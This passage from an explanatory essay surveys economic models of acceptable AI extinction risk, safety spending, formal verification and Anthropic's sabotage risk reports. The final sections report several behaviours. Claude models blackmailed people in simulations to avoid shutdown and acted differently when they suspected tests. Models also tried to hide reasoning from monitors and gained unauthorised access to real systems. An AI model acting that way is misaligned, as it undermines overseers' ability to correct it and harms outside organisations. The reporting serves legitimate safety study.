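| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth justifies little risk in the lower two rows, because wealth can make people only so much better off. Longer lives justify far more risk, since they directly offset the lives people stand to lose.

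Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the highest acceptable risk. With a risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the maximum from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the maximum from 30% to 91%. Jones assumes that birth rates stay the same, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and someone who cares about the distant future values all those extra people. In his simpler example, the number of births each year is fixed. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it.

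This seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste* because Jones's planner has to choose between launching now and never launching. A planner who could wait would lose very little of a long future by spending a few decades making the launch safer. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay while the risk can still fall. His simple model also has no growth once people stop using the AI, which makes stopping look worse than it would be. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds safety progress during a pause and growth without AI.

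Jones told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) that the AI entrepreneurs making the decision may tolerate more risk than the average person, and so be more willing to take such gambles.

### How much to spend

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American regulators value a life at around $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones also makes a rough comparison with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit its spread, mostly by reducing their economic activity.

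His baseline assumptions are:

- Without any spending, there is a 1% chance that AI causes extinction in ten years' time.
- Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

In the model, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a range of assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, though it was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

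The baseline result is inconsistent with Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. It would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model appears to include one year of costs but ten years of benefits. If the cost covers all ten years and nothing else changes, the best amount to spend on a 1% risk is zero, and spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%.

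There is still a good case for spending a lot. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At a 5% risk, recommended spending in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones also considers adding one future generation, as large as today's population, and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today. That raises his own baseline recommendation from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. In the corrected model, it raises the recommendation for a 1% risk from zero to between 2% and 3%.

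All these results depend on how much the spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Under Jones's baseline, the first $310 billion would reduce the chance of extinction by only about 1 in 29,000. If $1 billion of well-chosen research could achieve the same reduction, it would be an excellent investment, since that reduction is worth more than $100 billion counting only American lives.

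### What donors and developers spend

In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, an amount "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

Philanthropic spending is far smaller. The main funders of AI safety gave a little over $500 million in 2025, of which about $400 million came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. They plan to give a total of around $1.8 billion in 2026, still less than 0.01% of American GDP. These totals include some grants for policy and training work. They count some money twice, because some funders give through others, and they leave out what governments and AI companies spend on their own work.

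Company spending is harder to measure. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development computing power between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This self-reported figure covers only one week, excludes salaries, and depends on what Anthropic classes as safety work. If every developer spent the same share on safety, the industry would have to spend more than $5 trillion a year on research computing for the safety part to reach $310 billion.

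These figures are incomplete, but the gap between them and what Jones recommends is very large. Part of the gap arises because Jones counts any consumption that people give up to reduce the risk as safety spending, which would include the economic cost of slowing AI down. Researchers probably couldn't make good use of $310 billion a year at short notice, but a country could easily give up that much by delaying a profitable technology.

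Developers could also free up computing power for safety work by taking it from their customers or from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models this choice. Only the second option delays better AI, but it also gives safety researchers more time. In the baseline simulation, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is smaller. Slowing capability research as well lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. These results depend on Gan's assumptions about how productive safety research is. Even so, 14% is far above the 1% risk at which launching is the better choice in Binder's example.

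### Staking everyone's life

Häggström thinks developers are already acting wrongly, whatever the ideal launch date. In the taxi driver essay, he argues that the risk of extinction from AI is at least 10%, that developers have not shown it to be small, and that the people whose lives are at stake have had no say. He concludes that companies must not keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone.

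Häggström does not demand zero risk, since even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter". His own is 2%, because he hopes AI would save humanity from other dangers. In Binder's model, 2% would be the right threshold if the background risk were about 0.2% a year and safety improved at 10% a year. Häggström does not disclose his own figure, but says that it is well below the current risk.

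He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks add up. At a 2% risk of extinction per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases, so a sensible limit has to cover the whole series of models from every company.

Häggström's demand that developers prove their systems safe is reasonable even for someone who expects AGI to prevent other disasters. If the background risk from those disasters is 0.1% a year and the risk from launching AGI is 10%, a year's delay improves humanity's chances as long as it lowers the launch risk by about a tenth of a percentage point. To justify going ahead, a developer would have to argue that another year of safety work could not lower the launch risk by that much, or that the background risk is much higher.

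Häggström wants democratic consent after elections in which AI risk is a central issue, but future generations cannot vote. If Bostrom's model is right, voters who care only about their own lives might approve a launch at a 19% risk, even though waiting until the risk fell to 1% would give humanity a much better chance. Häggström deliberately leaves future generations out of his case because he thinks it is strong enough without them. Anyone who counts them would want a limit on the risk as well as a vote.

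### Could safety work make a disaster worse?

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) argues that more safety work could do harm, even though it seems like an obvious improvement in all these models. In the paper's example, a rock climber who is certain to fall is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling eventually, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now.

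They think AI may be similar, and set out four premises:

1. A serious AI failure will happen. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety work delays the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make the world worse.

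If all four claims are true, people should not do the safety work. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and invite readers to find the mistake.

An optimist can deny the first premise by arguing that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. One reply is that safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires precise control, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage by accident. Another response to the argument is to limit the damage when a failure happens. This can help with ordinary accidents, but it is doubtful that anyone could contain a failure of a very powerful AI.

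The argument holds even if failure is not certain. Suppose that without safety work, an early accident kills 10,000 people and ends the development of dangerous AI. Safety work prevents that accident, but developers then build a system that could kill all eight billion people. Measured by expected deaths alone, the safety work does more harm than good if the later system has more than a 1 in 800,000 chance of killing everyone.

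The weak point is the assumption that an early accident would end development. A climber with a broken ankle has to stop, but AI developers might continue after a disaster, and others might take their place. In that case, preventing the early accident saves 10,000 lives and may not make the later danger worse. The three philosophers discuss a similar objection and reply that safe-looking AI could attract more investment and bring the final disaster closer.

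The kind of safety work also matters. Training a model to make fewer embarrassing mistakes helps the developer sell it and build a stronger one. A test that can stop a release is more likely to hold development back. If the first premise were true, the best response would be to stop development, and the paper itself mentions a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence.

Binder describes a more limited way safety work could backfire. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and progress cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 1%. A government that fears destruction in a war might put its own background risk at 1% a year, and so be willing to launch at 9%. If researchers publish a technique that cuts the launch risk from 15% to 5%, that government will launch immediately. Without the technique, it would have waited about five years and launched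 at 9%, so publishing still makes the world safer in this example. Publishing makes things worse only if the government would otherwise have waited until someone had a system with a risk below 5%.

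## The demand for proof before building

Under both Bostrom's and Binder's models, people should launch AGI while some risk remains. A stricter proposal is that nobody should build AGI until someone can prove that it is safe. A proof covers every case, so it could in principle give confidence that no practical amount of testing can. The idea took shape in the 2000s at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became MIRI.

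### Yudkowsky and Goertzel

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, worried that an AI that rewrites its own code might slightly corrupt its goals in any rewrite, and that it could rewrite itself many times. Even if the chance of corruption were one in a million each time, its goals would have only a 37% chance of remaining intact after a million rewrites.

Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, used chip design as a model for verifying AI. Nobody can patch a chip with 155 million transistors after it leaves the factory, so engineers prove the design correct beforehand. A person chooses the main steps of the proof, one program fills in the details, and a simpler program checks every line. Because the checking is mechanical, a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. In 2006, neither people nor programs could do this alone,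 since people make mistakes in long proofs and programs had too many possible steps to search. Yudkowsky suggested that a true AI might combine a person's ability to choose steps with a program's accuracy, and use both to verify each change to itself, which would keep its goals stable.

A proof that an AI's goals are stable would not show that the AI is harmless. The same chapter distinguishes technical failure, in which an AI does not work as its builders expected, from philosophical failure, in which they tried to build the wrong thing. The proof would guard against one kind of technical failure, but an AI with a bad goal would still keep that goal.

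Some of the institute's supporters treated proof as a moral requirement. When Ben Goertzel, who led the open-source AGI project OpenCog, blogged about his work in 2010, commenters told him that creating AGI without a proof of its friendliness was essentially the same as killing everyone. Yet Goertzel had warmly praised Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, an earlier design document, and the institute had helped to fund OpenCog and made him its director of research.

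He replied in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea* (2010), a post that IEET, a futurist think tank, also published. The "Scary Idea" is that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will probably end the human race. Goertzel couldn't find a clear argument for it in print, so he put one together himself:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
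2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon drift into something with no respect for them.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it will probably improve itself very quickly, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AGI was provably friendly to begin with, this will probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

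He found the first claim fairly plausible and doubted the others. Human values have changed repeatedly and take many forms, which suggested to him that they are robust. He thought an AGI could rapidly improve itself, but only after it had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual.

He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof. Proofs about ideal computers may not hold for real ones, which obey physical laws that scientists sometimes revise. Nobody knew how to turn "friendly to humans" into a precise goal. He suspected that any highly intelligent system on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched one design, GOLEM, that he thought might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

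Goertzel wanted to start with simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics by experiment. He expected this work to produce a solid theory. Humanity could then decide whether to build something more powerful, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. Like Bostrom 16 years later, he counted the people who would die while they waited for AGI.

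Developers have since taken something like Goertzel's route, but the theory he expected has not emerged. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which drew on the views of more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries, reports that scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals or values, if any, frontier AI systems have. The institute's approach has not produced a provably safe AGI either.

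Goertzel was right that a demand for proof that nobody can meet is effectively a ban. That is a problem for people who want AGI soon, though MIRI now openly supports stopping. He was less convincing when he considered what would follow if the Scary Idea were true. He answered that showing something is possible is different from showing it is likely, but he also admitted that he had no strong sense of how likely a good outcome was if a seemingly friendly AGI improved itself very quickly. On Price's principle, that uncertainty is a reason for caution.

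In 2017 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute surveyed 45 AGI projects in 30 countries and found that most were not active on AGI safety. Academic projects mainly wanted to advance knowledge and tended to ignore safety, while corporate projects more often talked about benefiting humanity and did some safety work. A 2020 update by McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum counted 72 projects in 37 countries, and most still showed no sign of safety work. The surveys relied largely on public information, so they may have missed some private efforts. Even so, a rule requiring proof of safety before building would have had to bind dozens of projects in dozens of countries, and most of those projects had shown no interest in safety.

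### What it costs to prove that software works

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a precise specification under stated assumptions. For software, it usually goes like this:

1. Engineers write a specification, an exact description of what the program should do, in a formal language.
2. They describe the program in the same language, including what each instruction does to the computer's memory.
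3. They prove that every possible run of the program fits the specification.
4. A small, trusted program checks each step of the proof.

A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. Nobody could test them all, but a short proof can cover every one.

The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia finished the main proof in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code and took around two person-years to write. The proof took about 20 person-years, roughly half of which went into reusable tools and methods. It was some 200,000 lines long, or 23 for every line of C.

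The proof establishes that the C code does exactly what the specification describes, whatever programs run on top of it. This rules out crashes and several common kinds of security hole. Testing found 16 faults in the code before the proof began, and work on the proof uncovered another 144.

The seL4 proof also depended on other things working correctly, including the hardware, the code that starts the machine, about 600 lines of assembly language, and the compiler that translates C into instructions for the processor. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for one type of processor. In 2018, researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses that let attackers work out secrets from how long a processor takes to do things. The seL4 proof was still valid, but its model of the hardware did not include timing, so it gave no protection against such attacks.

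The effort did improve security. An American military research programme used seL4 and other verified components in several vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The components held up under sustained attack by expert testers, according to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme on mathematical proof and AI.

But seL4 has only 8,700 lines of code, and verifying it took 20 person-years. At that rate, verifying the Linux kernel, which has about 30 million lines, would take about 69,000 person-years. That estimate is probably too low, because verification effort has historically grown faster than system size.

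Frontier models raise a further difficulty because what they do depends on the particular numbers they contain. The code that runs a model is fairly short and mostly multiplies those numbers, so engineers could prove that it multiplies them correctly without learning anything about what the model will do.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a way to prove things about an AI's effects. It has three parts:

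- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects the world outside it.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, as long as the world model is right. Other people can check this proof.

A hot-water tank shows how the parts fit together. Suppose an AI controls the heater, and let x be the number of degrees by which the water is hotter than the room. Each minute the tank loses 10% of this extra heat. The heater can add at most 5 degrees a minute, because a simple limiter cuts off any larger command from the AI. Other disturbances add at most 1 degree. The world model is therefore

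x(next minute) ≤ 0.9 × x(now) + 5 + 1

The specification requires that x never goes above 70. If x is at most 70 now, then a minute later it is at most

0.9 × 70 + 6 = 69

So if the water starts within the limit, it stays there forever. The proof depends only on the limiter and the tank, so it would still hold if the AI were a huge neural network that nobody understands, or even if it were trying to boil the water.

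The proof fails if the world model is wrong, even if the arithmetic is correct. Suppose someone wraps the tank in better insulation, so that it loses only 8% of its extra heat each minute. Starting from 70 degrees, the water could reach 0.92 × 70 + 6 = 70.4 degrees and eventually approach 75.

Now suppose the AI is an agent that runs a company and can send only one email a minute, of at most 1,000 characters. Engineers could verify the output limiter in the same way. They could also write part of the specification. Ammann describes specifications that limit how much more likely a harmful outcome becomes compared with doing nothing. For example, an email might be allowed only if it raises the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people by less than 1 in 10 million. Harm in general is much harder to define than a number of deaths.

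The world model is the step that fails for this agent, because it would have to predict what recipients will do with each email, how other people will respond, and what the company's new products will make possible. Nobody has equations for this. A tank also loses heat, so the effect of each command fades. If disturbances in the tank grew by 10% a minute instead, no limit on the heater would keep the temperature down permanently. The effect of an email can grow, since a short message might persuade someone to sell a dangerous virus or give the agent access to another computer.

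Assuming the worst, as the physicists did with atmospheric ignition, doesn't work here. If the world model allows for the worst that any email could do, the verifier will reject every email, and the agent will be safe but useless to the company.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, has put £59 million into these ideas. Dalrymple was the first director of its Safeguarded AI programme. According to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), the programme originally aimed to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

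In late 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to pay a team to develop specialised AI that could write the necessary models and proofs. General-purpose models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected many of these abilities to appear without ARIA's help. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls telling colleagues that he would probably select none of the applicants. One of them asked why they didn't stop right then, and they did. ARIA redirected the £18 million for this work to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

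Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, says the programme also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely. It now focuses on making society more resilient, and its first priority is cybersecurity. One of Dalrymple's ideas was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet and are exposed to attackers who use AI. As of May 2026, the programme was due to end in late 2027.

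These are useful goals, and seL4 suggests that they are achievable. But Safeguarded AI began as an attempt to guarantee that powerful AI is safe, and it now mostly aims to protect other systems in a world where powerful AI exists. It also relies on frontier models to write the proofs, whereas the institute's supporters demanded proof before AGI was built. Ammann lists it as an open question whether such models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

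### When AI writes the proofs

In 2026, AI systems began writing machine-checked proofs of major theorems. This largely removes the obstacle Yudkowsky described 20 years earlier, that long proofs needed both human insight and mechanical care. It also weakens the objection that verification takes too much work. If AI cut the work needed for seL4's proof by a factor of 1,000, the proof would take one person about a week.

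Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because the checker will reject any invalid step. Dalrymple points out that proofs are also harder to game than ordinary tests. A proof has to cover every case, whereas a model can sometimes pass a set of tests without solving the problem, for instance by writing code that handles only the tested cases.

An AI can still prove the wrong thing. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the AI can prove that it does. The specification should also have required that the output contain the same numbers as the input. A similar omission would be much harder to spot in a specification for an AI that runs a hospital.

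Mathematicians agree on what a famous conjecture states long before anyone can prove it, so a machine-checked proof settles the matter. No one has written an equivalent statement for "this AGI is harmless". Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still need to examine carefully. The programme's goals therefore include tools that show reviewers unusual cases and hidden assumptions.

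People also disagree about what the specification should contain. Song and colleagues call disagreement about how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", though they add that societies have accepted ways of handling it, such as voting. A proof cannot determine what level of risk is acceptable, and ARIA has funded research on how the people affected could decide this.

Under the formula from Ord and colleagues, a perfect proof would reduce the risk to zero if its assumptions are true, but the risk that they are false would remain. If there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important, and a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case, the total risk is still 1 in 10,000, which is 1,000 times Price's crude limit. More work on the proof would not reduce that risk, so the effort should go into checking the model.

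A proof checker can only confirm that conclusions follow from a world model. Someone still has to compare the model with the world, even if an AI wrote it. An optimist might expect AIs that can prove major theorems to write excellent world models soon, and they may well write better ones than people can. But for an AGI that invents new technologies, much of the evidence needed to check the model will not exist yet.

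### What proof can assure now

Song and colleagues wrote in 2025 that formal verification gives "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", and that existing methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave. Big advances in AI have since made proofs easier to produce, but the second judgement still seems right because the models and specifications needed for that assurance are still missing.

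They suggest more modest uses, such as verifying the code that an AI writes or the software that is supposed to contain it. A proof that a containment system has no exploitable bugs would be valuable because a capable AI might keep searching for them. The proof would not rule out the AI persuading an employee to let it out, unless the specification also covered employees' behavior.

Another option is to have a model learn how to do a task and then write an ordinary program that does it. Developers could verify this program and use it without the model. Song and colleagues compare the model to a physicist, who could write down a method for steering a rocket but not exactly how they recognise their own mother. Similarly, only some of what an AI has learned would fit into a verifiable program. The approach could work well for flight control or encryption, but not for running a company.

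Touzet and colleagues want more research on provably safe systems and would use proof mainly for the most severe dangers. That seems a better target than general friendliness, since a narrow prohibition is easier to state. But proving that an AGI will never help to create a pandemic would require a very good model of biology and of the people the AGI talks to.

### The case for simulation

Some critics think formal proof is the wrong tool for AGI. In online debates about Yudkowsky's position, one critic compared AGI to a system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Such a system has to work the first time, and nobody can test it in a real nuclear war. The critic argued that engineers improve it through repeated trials in simulation and have little use for formal verification. On this view, developers could do the same with an AGI's moral behaviour by placing it in a simulated world, watching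 what it does and correcting its faults before release. Another critic remarked that AI researchers had been making mistakes for decades, few of which had caused much damage.

One clear advantage of simulation over proof is that nobody has to define harm in advance. People can watch what an AI does and recognise that something has gone wrong, even if they could never have written the rule it broke. Simulations also let developers study a complete system, including the parts they do not understand.

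A simulation is a world model too. If the designers leave out something important, the tests will miss it, just as a proof would. A simulation also covers only the cases people run, so it has the usual limits of statistical testing.

An AI, unlike a missile, might behave differently in a simulation. Song and colleagues note that researchers have already seen current AI systems behave differently depending on whether they infer that their situation is simulated or real. An AGI that wanted power would have a reason to behave well until it was sure its situation was real. A more capable AGI would require a more convincing simulation, and developers would need to know more about its ability to detect flaws than they could safely find out.

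The harmless record of past mistakes is weak evidence too, for the reason Byrnes gives about gradual testing: earlier AI systems had little power.

Developers can combine the two methods with monitoring during use. Ammann proposes continually checking whether new observations still fit the mathematical model behind a proof. In the hot-water tank, a thermometer would show the water cooling by 8% a minute instead of 10%, and the operators could turn down the heater before the temperature reached the limit. For an AGI, this would work only if the first sign of an error in the mathematical model appeared while people could still shut the system down.

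## Anthropic's risk reports

Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe, so a developer that wants to use or release one has to argue from incomplete evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first full argument of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025. The report says Anthropic knew of no similar document from any other leading developer. Later reports cover more capable models, and Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned AI has risen from "very low" to "low".

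### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic makes these arguments under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risk. The policy sets capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs stronger protections. For example, in May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with filters that block help with biological weapons.

The version in force that year also required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case", which is close to a safety case, if a model crossed a threshold that none had yet reached. The case would have to identify the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them "to acceptable levels".

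Version 3 took effect in February 2026, and Anthropic published its first report under it, *Risk Report* (2026), that month. Anthropic now expects to publish a report every three to six months, covering all its models, including those that only its staff use. For each danger, it estimates both the risk it adds to what other developers already cause and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The second estimate is important because ten companies with equally dangerous models could each truthfully say that stopping alone would change little.

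The February report also concludes that Anthropic's work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because the risks are low and the work keeps the company in a position to do useful things, such as making safety practices workable and informing the world about AI. Unlike an acceptable level of risk, which limits harm, a cost-benefit test allows more risk if the benefits are larger. Bostrom and Jones also weigh risks against benefits, but they use numbers that other people can change to recalculate the result. Anthropic judges without such numbers whether its existence as a leading AI company is worth the danger.

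### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

The October 2025 report was a practice run. Claude Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold that would require an affirmative case, so no decision depended on the result. Anthropic (2025) mostly used evidence from before 20 August and finished the report on 26 October. Opus 4 had been on sale since May. By the time the report came out, Anthropic had released newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report did not cover.

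The report is about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a misaligned model takes by itself and that make a later catastrophe more likely. A model might deliberately do poor safety research, for instance, or interfere with the training of its successors. Harm that people cause on purpose with a model's help is outside the report's scope. Anthropic examined nine such pathways, mainly inside its own offices or a major government, where a model would have the most access to important systems. It made three general claims about Opus 4:

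1. It is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next, though it may still do clearly misaligned things in rare situations.

The evidence for the first claim came from capability tests and everyday use. Opus 4 still made occasional mistakes in two-digit arithmetic and wrote code that relied on nonexistent functions.

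For the second, Anthropic ran three tests of whether the model could carry out sabotage-related tasks without a monitor noticing. The model did badly. In one test, it kept mentioning its secret task in its written reasoning, though it was supposed to conceal the task. Anthropic admitted that the model might have done noticeably better with better instructions, so these results may understate what it could do.

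The third claim relied on an alignment audit that included well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of human interaction with the models. The auditors found no sign of coherent hidden goals. In extreme simulated situations, Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people to avoid being shut down, and did so more often than earlier models. But it almost always described its actions openly.

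Anthropic also tested the audit in two exercises. In each, researchers trained a model to misbehave subtly, and the audit's methods were good enough to find the fault. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a method that missed three-quarters of such faults would still have about a 6% chance of finding both. Planted faults may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

Automated monitoring also covered most internal use of Anthropic's coding tool, but only after the fact. People and programs reviewed code before it entered shared systems. Anthropic did not consider any one of these measures strong.

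For each claim, Anthropic considers whether the model could have distorted the evidence through deliberate deception, and concludes that this is highly unlikely. This conclusion depends largely on the first two claims, because a model that makes frequent mistakes and cannot hide its reasoning could hardly fool dozens of different tests. The argument therefore gets weaker as models improve, and Anthropic expected that models might fairly soon be able to deliberately subvert many of its assessments.

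### The reviewers' disagreements

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR each reviewed the pilot. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the review for the Anthropic team, whose job includes challenging the company's safety arguments. Bowman and colleagues report that both groups agreed with the overall rating but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

METR read the full report, including passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, as well as a draft of the internal review. It sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm and interviewed staff. An earlier draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. After several rounds of revision on both sides, the final version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones.

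The main disagreement was over the second claim. METR thought Anthropic had not said clearly enough which tasks counted as complex. A simple thought, such as recognising a test, might never appear in a model's written reasoning. Opus 4 could therefore "in theory" have misaligned tendencies that the tests did not reveal. METR considered this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and experience with earlier models, and did not think the issue led to significant risk.

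METR also thought Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with a very elaborate setup, such as one that combined 1,000 attempts. That would contradict part of the first claim, but such a setup would be expensive and impractical, and METR thought the model would still be far from able to cause a catastrophe.

METR's questions also exposed a mistake inside Anthropic. The company relies on reading a model's written reasoning to see whether it is planning something harmful. But Anthropic's training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information there, which makes the reasoning less trustworthy. Anthropic writes that "internal miscommunications" about this became clear only when METR asked. It has since moved away from such training. An honest internal review could easily have missed the problem, because the reviewers might have shared the same misunderstanding.

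### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026 Anthropic again rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", this time for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was not available when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model.

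The February report also covered the risk that AI could automate research and speed up science, especially AI development, so much that people lose control of the results or a few people gain too much power. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" as well. In May, METR (2026) published a review of this part of the report and expected Anthropic to update the public version.

Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much more capable. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), from April, considers separately whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. In symbols,

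P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, yet rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Under the formula, a better-aligned model can still pose more risk. If a new model were half as likely to attempt something harmful but four times as likely to succeed, the risk would double. Mythos Preview was better at getting around restrictions than earlier models, and staff let it work more independently. It also differed more from its predecessor than earlier models had from theirs, so Anthropic put less weight on its experience with those models.

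While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors made the model dangerous, but said the same standard of care "would be insufficient for more capable future models". Anthropic released the model only to selected customers. This removed just part of the risk, because its staff used the model widely and most of the threats in these reports concern use inside the company.

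Anthropic kept the "very low" rating in June for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two configurations of the same model, and in July for Opus 5. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Two weeks later, its August report changed the rating to "low".

| Date | Models | Rating of the risk from misalignment |
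|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5, Fable 5 | Very low |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5, an unreleased model | Low |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 | Low |

Anthropic therefore raised Mythos 5's risk rating from "very low" to "low", although the model itself had not changed. In its account of the 5.1 models, Anthropic attributes the new rating to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic wrote in August that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and senior staff disagreed about whether to change the rating.

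Raising the rating for that reason makes sense. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100,000 if Anthropic's argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it is not. Someone who is 99% sure of the argument should put the overall risk at about 1 in 9,000. If the incidents reduce that confidence to 95%, the risk rises to about 1 in 2,000, even though nobody has found a dangerous goal in any model.

### What the earlier reports missed

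Anthropic first looked for incidents in about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three. The search missed some records, which staff came across in August while preparing files for METR, and these contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

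In all four cases, the model was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents show that a model can do real damage just by persisting with the task it was given, but they do not show that any model wanted power.

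The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It went unnoticed for about seven months, so nobody at Anthropic knew about it when the company rated that model's risk in February. A lack of known incidents is reassuring only if people would have noticed one.

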